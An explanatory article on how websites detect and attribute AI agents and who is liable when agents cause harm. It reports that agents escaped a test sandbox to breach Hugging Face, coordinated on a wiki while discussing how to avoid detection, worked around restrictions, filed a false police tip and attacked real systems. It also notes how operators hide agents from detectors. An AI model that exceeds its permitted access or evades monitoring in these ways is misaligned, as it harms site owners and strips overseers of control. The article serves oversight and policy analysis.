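Before the hotel can revoke an agent's permission or report it, the hotel has to know which visitor is the agent. If the agent doesn't identify itself, the hotel must first detect it, by recognising that the visitor is software, and then attribute the activity, by working out whose software it is. Detection can succeed without attribution, as when a moderator deletes spam posts without learning who sent them.

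### How many agents identify themselves

Only one of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* signed its requests, and six passed for human visitors. A site could recognise the other 23 only by name, address or behaviour. A newer but smaller test by Fayolle and colleagues had similar results.

Both studies counted products, so they don't show what share of visits comes from agents that identify themselves. Both came before Meta's Muse, which according to Amazon doesn't identify itself either. One agent as popular as Muse may matter more to a shop than most of the products in the Index combined.

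Surveys of products also leave out the agents that AI companies use only internally, for training and tests. Site owners have no reason to expect these agents. Several of the incidents that came to light in 2026 involved such agents.

### Browser traits, timing and behaviour

A web page can read the screen size, fonts, time zone and graphics hardware of a visitor's browser. A browser on a rented server may have no graphics card, or its time zone may not match the country of its IP address. Under the web standard for automation, a browser also sets the `navigator.webdriver` flag to "true" while a program is controlling it. An operator can switch this flag off, so it mostly catches software whose operator isn't trying to hide it.

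These methods don't help much if Ana's agent runs in her own browser, because the platform then sees the same fonts, screen, time zone and IP address as when she browses herself.

Timing may still distinguish agents from people. An agent often pauses for several seconds while its model works out the next step, then fills in a whole form at once. A person types one key at a time, corrects mistakes and, over a few days, stops to sleep. Li used this kind of evidence to study the agents on Moltbook. But an operator can add random delays, and people whose browsers fill in their addresses also complete forms instantly.

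Sites can also look at a visitor's behavior, such as mouse movements and which pages they open. Some set traps, such as a link hidden from people. A crawler that reads the page's code may follow the link, but an agent that works from screenshots won't see it. The trap may also catch blind visitors, whose screen readers might read the link aloud.

Disguised software can go unrecognised for a long time, as Wikipedia found. In May 2025 the site recorded a rise in visits that its systems classed as human. A spike from Brazil turned out to be bots, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. heise online's *Wikipedia* adds that these bots tried to evade Wikipedia's detection, and that the Wikimedia Foundation needed new methods of analysis to recognise them. Human page views between March and August were 8% lower than a year earlier, a fall that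 Wikipedia could easily have missed if it had kept counting the bots as human.

This also makes it hard to tell how well any detector works in daily use. Researchers running a laboratory test know which visitors are agents, but a website's operators know only about the agents they have already caught.

### Why half the flagged visitors may be human

When agents are rare, even a very good detector can flag more humans than agents. Suppose the hotel's site has 10,000 visitors, of whom 1% are agents. Its detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the humans, so it flags 95 of the 100 agents and 99 of the 9,900 humans. Of the 194 flagged visitors, 51% are human, although the detector classifies about 99% of all visitors correctly.

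If *p* is the share of visitors who are agents, *d* the share of agents the detector catches and *f* the share of humans it flags, then the human share of flagged visitors is

(1 − *p*)*f* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table shows how this changes with each number. All the figures are illustrative and rounded.

| Agents among 10,000 visitors | Agents caught | Humans wrongly flagged | Agents flagged | Humans flagged | Human share of flags |
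|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 10 | 95% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 91% |

With 99 humans for every agent, flagging fewer humans makes a detector's flags much more reliable, while catching more agents barely helps. The share of agents among visitors matters just as much, so a detector that works well for a busy shop could be nearly useless on a small forum that agents seldom visit.

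A second test would help if it made different mistakes from the first. If the hotel gave flagged visitors a second, independent test with the same error rates, it would still catch 90 agents and would wrongly flag only one human. Real tests are rarely independent. Both may flag someone who uses a screen reader or a privacy-focused browser, and will probably flag that person again on the next visit.

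The harm also depends on how the hotel responds to a flag. Asking 99 people to touch a fingerprint sensor takes each of them a few seconds, while blocking them could lose the hotel 99 bookings. But the gentler response is easier to get past, as with Reddit's human checks.

Operators who want to hide can test their agents against a detector until the agents pass, so the five agents that the hotel misses probably include the ones it most wanted to find. Even when the hotel correctly flags an agent, it still doesn't know from the flag whom to contact.

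### The agents on DseWiki

DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. On 24 May 2026 AI agents began posting lists of links there. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. Activity increased sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in a week. It stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, takes these dates from *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a report by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen.

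The four researchers, who had no connection with the wiki, published their report on 4 September, more than three months after the moderator first noticed the edits. They had started looking for other agents on the open internet after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a platform for sharing AI models. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of websites agents might be able to write to, and its suggestions included early wikis. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the team found the activity in late August.

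Counts of what the agents left behind range from more than 15,000 edits to about 18,000 posts. Willison says the agents seemed to be working on tests with a time limit and were leaving each other answers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) says the tests were probably meant to measure hacking ability, while Willison describes them as web research. At least one page was named after data on construction wages, which fits Willison's description better.

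The researchers had several reasons to think the agents were OpenAI's, none of them conclusive:

- About half the agents used names that suggested a link with the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". An impostor could have chosen the same names.
- About 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. So do a great many other companies.
- The messages dealt with technical questions of the kind that AI companies use to train and test their models.
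- OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly afterwards. That suggests the company knew about the agents, though employees might also have been curious about a site where somebody else was using OpenAI's name.

Together these clues were strong evidence, because an impostor would have had to fake all of them months before anyone was looking. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026).

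Before the report came out, OpenAI told Seetharaman and Satter that it couldn't respond meaningfully to findings it hadn't seen, because they and the researchers had refused to show it the report. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. The company denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and so didn't belong in its report on that breach.

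Signed requests could have shortened the delay considerably. If the edits of late May had carried OpenAI's signature, the moderator could have complained to the company on 2 June, two weeks before the busiest week, when about three-quarters of the edits were made. But the wiki's software is more than twenty years old and almost certainly doesn't check signatures, so somebody would have had to add that feature or route the site's traffic through a company that checks them.

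OpenAI would also have had to sign the traffic of agents that it was only training or testing. It might not want to, because Chen and colleagues found that some sites serve different pages to visitors that give an AI company's name, which could spoil a test. The agents might not have signed if they had the choice, since some of their messages were about avoiding detection. So the company would have to add the signature outside the agents' control, where their traffic leaves its network.

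A registry would hardly have helped, because the moderator could have found OpenAI's contact details in a minute but had no firm evidence that OpenAI was the company to write to. Microsoft could probably have worked out which customer was using the addresses if the moderator had complained and Microsoft had taken spam on a nearly abandoned wiki seriously.

The wiki could have limited the agents' activity without knowing who ran them. They used 3,700 names, with about five posts per name, so blocking them one at a time would not have worked. Even in their busiest week, together they averaged only about 1.3 edits a minute, well under the 20 a minute that English Wikipedia allows a single bot. But a cap of 50 edits a day for the whole site would have cut that week's total from about 13,000 to 350, and the wiki's human editors would hardly have noticed it.

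By 9 September, researchers had identified at least 12 more affected sites, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026). Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers were finding them.

### What the Wikimedia Foundation found

These reports prompted the Wikimedia Foundation to check its own sites for agents, especially those run by OpenAI. It published its findings on 5 October in a statement by Selena Deckelmann, which Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes at length. The foundation described three kinds of activity by agents it believes OpenAI operated.

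The agents had edited Wikimedia's wikis without seeking approval as bots. Almost all of their edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, where editors practise, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation thinks these may have been malicious. It published a list of the edits so that volunteers can examine them.

Agents also tried and failed to compromise Etherpad, a note-taking tool that the foundation hosts for its community. Others used it to keep notes on their tasks.

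The third kind was heavy traffic. The agents made millions of requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets people search the foundation's database of facts. This traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the query service on 13 May. The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data, or that agents had used its sites to coordinate.

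The statement came nearly five months after the outage. Most of that time passed before the investigation began, because nobody had known there was anything to investigate. The foundation also complained that the activity was difficult and laborious to attribute. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Greig reports what evidence linked it to OpenAI, and the foundation's wording ("believe", "likely") is cautious. The investigation concentrated on one company, so it may have missed agents that belonged to others. OpenAI didn't respond to Greig's request for comment.

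Signatures would have been most useful for the heavy traffic. On the day of the outage, staff could have counted the queries signed by each operator, limited the heaviest user and called the company. They could also have determined whether OpenAI's queries contributed to the outage, which the foundation still can't say for certain. A truthful user-agent string would have done nearly as well, as long as nobody was impersonating OpenAI.

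Signatures would have made less difference to the sandbox edits. People use sandboxes for tests, so a few more test edits, signed or not, gave volunteers no reason to look closer. But if the foundation had kept the signatures, it could have searched its logs for one company's key once it started looking, instead of piecing together clues.

As with DseWiki, a registry would have added little, since the foundation knows how to reach OpenAI. But it might have helped if OpenAI had registered its test agents separately from its public ones, because the foundation could then have limited the tests while admitting ChatGPT's visits on behalf of readers. The foundation asked for something similar, saying that AI companies' systems should at a minimum be ones that "non-profit website owners like us can easily identify".

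### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic found similar cases in its own records. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. These actions occurred during tests and while Anthropic's staff were using the model. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

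In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026; The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...*, 2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

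The police could have learned on the same day that the tip came from Anthropic's systems if it had carried a signature and the website had checked for one. But a site that collects tips about murders has good reason not to look too closely at who is writing, since witnesses may be afraid. A label would have suited the site better, because if the software had marked the tip as automated, the police could have set it aside without collecting information about the people who send real tips.

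Neither would have helped Anthropic notice the problem on its own. The company could have learned of it sooner only if the police had complained to it, and they had little reason to investigate a message already in the spam folder. A registry would not have helped, because the tip included no name to look up.

Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. For agents under test, this is much more reliable than identifying them, because an agent without internet access can't send a false tip to the police website.

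In September Anthropic described four earlier incidents in which Claude attacked real systems during security tests. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). An agent that believes it is in a simulation has no reason to identify itself to a website. Software could sign every outgoing request regardless of what the agent believes.

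### What tracing costs

Anthropic had to scan 481 million transcripts to find those four incidents. OpenAI's search is larger. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began working back month by month through about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records. The company calculated that one person would need about 66 million years to read that much plain text without a break.

AI does some of the sifting. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that this costs OpenAI more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI planned to add computing power as it refined the process.

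OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI said it tends to notify an organisation even when it is unclear whether the information an agent saw was meant to be public, so that the organisation can check for itself. A notification therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent saw private information or broke into anything.

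Detection has been slow even when the intrusion was serious. In June, OpenAI's agents accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data about bushfires. OpenAI discovered this on 29 September and told the state government after a 48-hour review. Apparently nobody in New South Wales had noticed before then. A signature on the requests would have identified OpenAI to anyone who examined them, but it wouldn't have prompted anyone to look.

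OpenAI can pay for such a search, but Greig reports the foundation's concern that many websites lack the staff or money to investigate agents or repair the damage. The volunteer who cleaned up DseWiki did not have 50 petabytes of records to search. Only the company that ran the agents could see what they had done across all the sites they visited.

AI companies could make future searches much faster by keeping a separate log of every request that leaves their networks. The log would need to record only the time, the site's address and a reference to the agent responsible, so it would take up a tiny fraction of the space of the agents' full records. If New South Wales asked whether OpenAI's agents had visited its website in June, OpenAI could look up the answer in minutes. Its staff would still have to read the full records to find out what the agents had done there and whether anyone had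 permitted it.

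## Who is held responsible

Records that show whose agent caused harm don't settle who has to pay for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. A court may also have to decide who should have prevented the harm and whether the law allows compensation for that kind of loss.

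### Forty rooms and four parties to blame

Suppose Ana asks for one room and her assistant books forty, at 264 euros each. The hotel notices too late to resell the other 39 and loses 10,296 euros. The law varies by country, but the hotel could make a case against Ana, the start-up and the laboratory, and all three could blame the hotel.

The hotel would bring a contract claim against Ana, the user. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. Ana also chose the assistant and would have benefited from a good booking. Her best defence is a signed grant for one room, if the hotel received it. If she gave the assistant her password instead, the hotel saw only an order from her account, and she would find it much harder to avoid paying.

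The start-up, as operator, could most easily have prevented the mistake, for instance by capping the number of rooms. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They argue that operators can't excuse themselves by calling agents unpredictable. Courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen, and it is well known from published incidents that agents can exceed their instructions.

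The start-up's best defence is that the hotel lost only money. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for carelessness when the loss is purely financial and the two sides had no contract. The hotel might therefore have to claim from Ana, who could then try to recover the money from the start-up if its terms of service allow it.

The laboratory that developed the model is less directly involved in the booking. It didn't write the assistant's instructions or set its limits, and it may supply thousands of other start-ups. But being less involved doesn't always protect a supplier from legal claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court let a case proceed on the claim that Workday, a supplier of AI hiring software, had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The court did not find Workday liable in that ruling.

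The hotel could also try to show that the model was a defective product. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive that counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so it would help a guest injured by a faulty robot but not a hotel that lost bookings.

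The hotel, which was the platform in this case, accepted an order for forty rooms from one guest. A court might reduce its damages if a simple cap would have prevented the loss, especially if the hotel had received Ana's grant and ignored it. Other users may also blame the platform. When an OpenClaw agent cancelled a gym member's reservation, for example, the member had good reason to complain to the gym, because its system had allowed the cancellation.

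### The Hugging Face lawsuits

Nobody disputes whose agents carried out the Hugging Face hack, which US courts are now considering. OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its AI had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August.

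Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission or causing someone else to. LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, which prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

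That section removes one defence, but LASST may still have to prove that OpenAI knowingly caused the access, which is difficult if the agents escaped from a test. The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" but accepts that the breach was serious.

The day after LASST filed its suit, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them eventually took part in compromising Hugging Face. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, wanted the ordinary rule to apply to developers: "if you break it, you pay for it."

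Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told Liu that existing laws on negligence, product liability, and unfair or deceptive practices may apply to the breach. But he expected years of confusing court decisions unless legislation becomes clearer. Criminal law is a particular problem because many offences require proof of what a human intended. Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability, meaning responsibility without proof of fault, for agents that kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

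California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November on a different theory. Boone reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. Bonta calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community as a whole. His theory looks easier to prove than LASST's in one respect, because it concerns OpenAI's own decisions about safeguards and doesn't require treating the agents' break-in as OpenAI's act.

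California, which is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

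Both cases were apparently still undecided in early December 2026, and neither is likely to settle who compensates victims. LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and doesn't ask for damages. Bonta wants court-ordered changes and any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI both developed and operated these agents, so the cases also won't show how a court would divide responsibility between a laboratory and a start-up that uses its model.

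### Companies run by agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), by two law professors and a philosopher, proposes a new kind of company for cases in which nobody can tell whose agent acted.

In a fictional example, a man lets an AI agent improve his home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents tell him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the change.

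Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects each action to a human who may be responsible for it, from "thick" identity, which separates AI agents from one another so that the law can penalise the one that misbehaved. They think thin identity isn't enough because the responsible human may be abroad or have no money, and because no user can supervise everything an agent does. They compare relying on it to a legal system that could hold Walmart liable for an employee's violent rampage but could take no action against the employee.

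One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AI agents run. Like other companies, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued.

1. Ana registers the A-corp, discloses that she owns it and gives it some money. A public registry records its public key.
2. Her assistant receives the secret key and uses it to run the A-corp. It can issue narrower permissions to sub-agents, such as one to book a single room for up to 280 euros.
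3. The hotel checks the sub-agent's signature and permission against the registry. A request for forty rooms fails.
4. If a harmful order does pass the check, the hotel can sue the A-corp. It can't normally see who owns the A-corp, but investigators can find out.

The A-corp proposal resembles the delegation credentials that South and colleagues designed, but adds a legal entity. Under the proposal, the law would treat any action signed with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own. Ana's company couldn't avoid liability by arguing that a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions, and the hotel wouldn't have to work out which copy of the software made the mistake.

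Arbel and colleagues rely on the A-corp's money to establish thick identity. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, so it has reason to avoid lawsuits that would take both from the A-corp, and to share control only with agents that share its goals. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that choose badly to run out of money and disappear, leaving those that behave like single agents with stable goals.

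The argument for thin identity is much stronger than this one, because companies and digital signatures already exist, while nobody has shown that agents would manage an A-corp's assets as carefully as the theory requires. The threat of losing money also can't prevent malfunctions, because an agent that books forty hotel rooms by mistake doesn't expect a lawsuit. A-corps that keep making such mistakes might go bankrupt, but only after harming the hotels they dealt with.

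Arbel and colleagues think registration will eventually have to be compulsory, because some people, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, have no chance to check an agent's credentials, and others, such as money launderers, would rather not check a customer's. They would therefore require agents that take economically significant actions to act through a registered A-corp, and require businesses to check the credentials of agents they deal with. A business that didn't check could become jointly liable for any harm the agent caused.

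### Empty companies and small operators

An A-corp could have too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Arbel and colleagues would give its owners limited liability, as in ordinary companies, so an owner would normally lose only what they had put in. If Ana's A-corp held 300 euros, the hotel could recover less than 3% of its 10,296-euro loss. A company that wanted to run risky agents could set up many A-corps and keep very little money in each.

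Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already "pierce the corporate veil", making owners pay personally when they have underfunded a company or used it to hide fraud. They want courts to do this readily for A-corps, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary. They also expect businesses to refuse large deals with A-corps that couldn't cover the damage. But a small hotel is unlikely to bring a second lawsuit, against the owner, over 10,000 euros. Compulsory insurance, like that for cars, would be more reliable.

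The registered owner might also not be the person in charge. American law currently makes it easy to hide a company's owners. Delaware doesn't require a new limited liability company to name them, and the US Treasury exempts companies created in the United States from reporting them. A-corps would have to disclose their owners, but a scammer could pay someone else to register as the owner, much as people could rent out personhood credentials.

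Small operators would bear a large share of the cost. A hobbyist who runs OpenClaw at home would have to form a company, fund it and manage its keys before the agent could buy anything, and compulsory insurance would add to the expense. Arbel and colleagues offer a lighter version that covers only high-risk fields, such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, and activities like driving that can injure strangers. This would exempt most hobbyists, but it would also leave out the hotel's booking.

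The duty to check credentials creates another problem because a business can't always tell an agent from a person. Under the proposal, people acting for themselves would face no new checks, but a hotel that could be liable for every agent it missed might check everyone, or pay a company like Cloudflare to do it.

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, has argued for banning companies run by software because they would mostly be useful for crime, and has warned that they would move to the countries with the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues respond that governments could require registration from anyone who wants to sell in American markets or buy computing power. This might work on large operators, but someone who runs a downloaded model at home already has the computing power.

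### Are existing duties enough?

The main alternative is to leave responsibility with the people and companies that use agents. Arbel and colleagues cite *Responsible AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, as an example. The paper argues that existing technical and commercial systems already limit much of what agents could do wrong, and that responsibility should stay with humans and the firms that deploy agents.

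On this view, a court doesn't need to count the assistant's sub-agents, because the start-up is responsible for all of them. The start-up keeps the records and sets the limits, and it may have insurance. If it expects to pay for mistakes, it has good reason to sign its requests and log its agents' actions, even without a registration law. California's section 1714.46 supports this approach by preventing companies from blaming the software.

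This argument is persuasive when a known company with enough money runs the agent, as with OpenAI and Hugging Face. It is less persuasive when the operator is anonymous, bankrupt or abroad. Compulsory registration is meant for those cases, but those operators are the least likely to register. Its main benefit may therefore be to give platforms better grounds for refusing unregistered agents.

Blycha and colleagues take a middle position and would also register AI systems, but as legal objects tied to an identified person or organisation, not as companies run by AI. The hotel could then look up who is responsible for the assistant, and the assistant would own nothing. They warn that strict liability without this infrastructure could discourage people from using agents, because nobody would have a practical way to manage or insure the risk.

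### Binding rules, bills and guidance

Some of the rules that apply to agents are binding, but much of the recent work on agent identity is guidance.

| Measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code, section 1714.46 | Bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously | Binding since January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Harm from defective products, including software | Binding, applies from 9 December 2026 |
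| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Oversight, records and registration of systems | Adopted, but mostly postponed to December 2027 |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Liability of developers and operators when agents hack | Not law |
| CLAIM Act | Easier lawsuits against AI developers | Not law |
| NIST's work on agent identity | How organisations identify and authorise agents | Voluntary |
| ITU focus group | Trust in agents | Preparatory work for voluntary standards |
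| Singapore Consensus | Traceable identity for agents | Expert agreement, not binding |

The EU AI Act comes closest to compulsory registration. It requires providers to enter most high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants, in an EU database. Each entry describes a product, so it wouldn't identify the copy a particular customer is running. Businesses that use these systems must assign trained people to oversee them and must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A hotel-booking assistant wouldn't normally count as high-risk, so these duties wouldn't apply to Ana's start-up, but the Act's labelling rules would.

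Recent US federal proposals concern who can sue or be punished. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), published the same day, still called Hawley's legislation "upcoming".

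A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes what appears to be the same proposal as a draft. A law like this could help the hotel sue the laboratory behind Ana's assistant. As reported, neither proposal would require anyone to register an agent.

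NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper in February 2026 on applying existing identity standards, such as OAuth, to agents, and asked for comments. Private companies don't have to follow NIST's guidance, but many do, and a court may consider common practice when deciding whether an operator was careless. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, has a focus group on trust in agents. ITU focus groups prepare material for the committees that write its standards, which are voluntary unless a country makes them law.

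The 2026 Singapore Consensus has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, some from AI companies and government safety institutes. Its companion report on agents, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), lists traceable identity second among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The main report also makes it a research priority to identify and authenticate agents so that people can trace their actions. It describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", so operators are not required to follow it.

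Governments are also still working out how to identify the AI agents they use. In August, Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence agencies, said the government had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). His office planned to start testing tools for this in the autumn.
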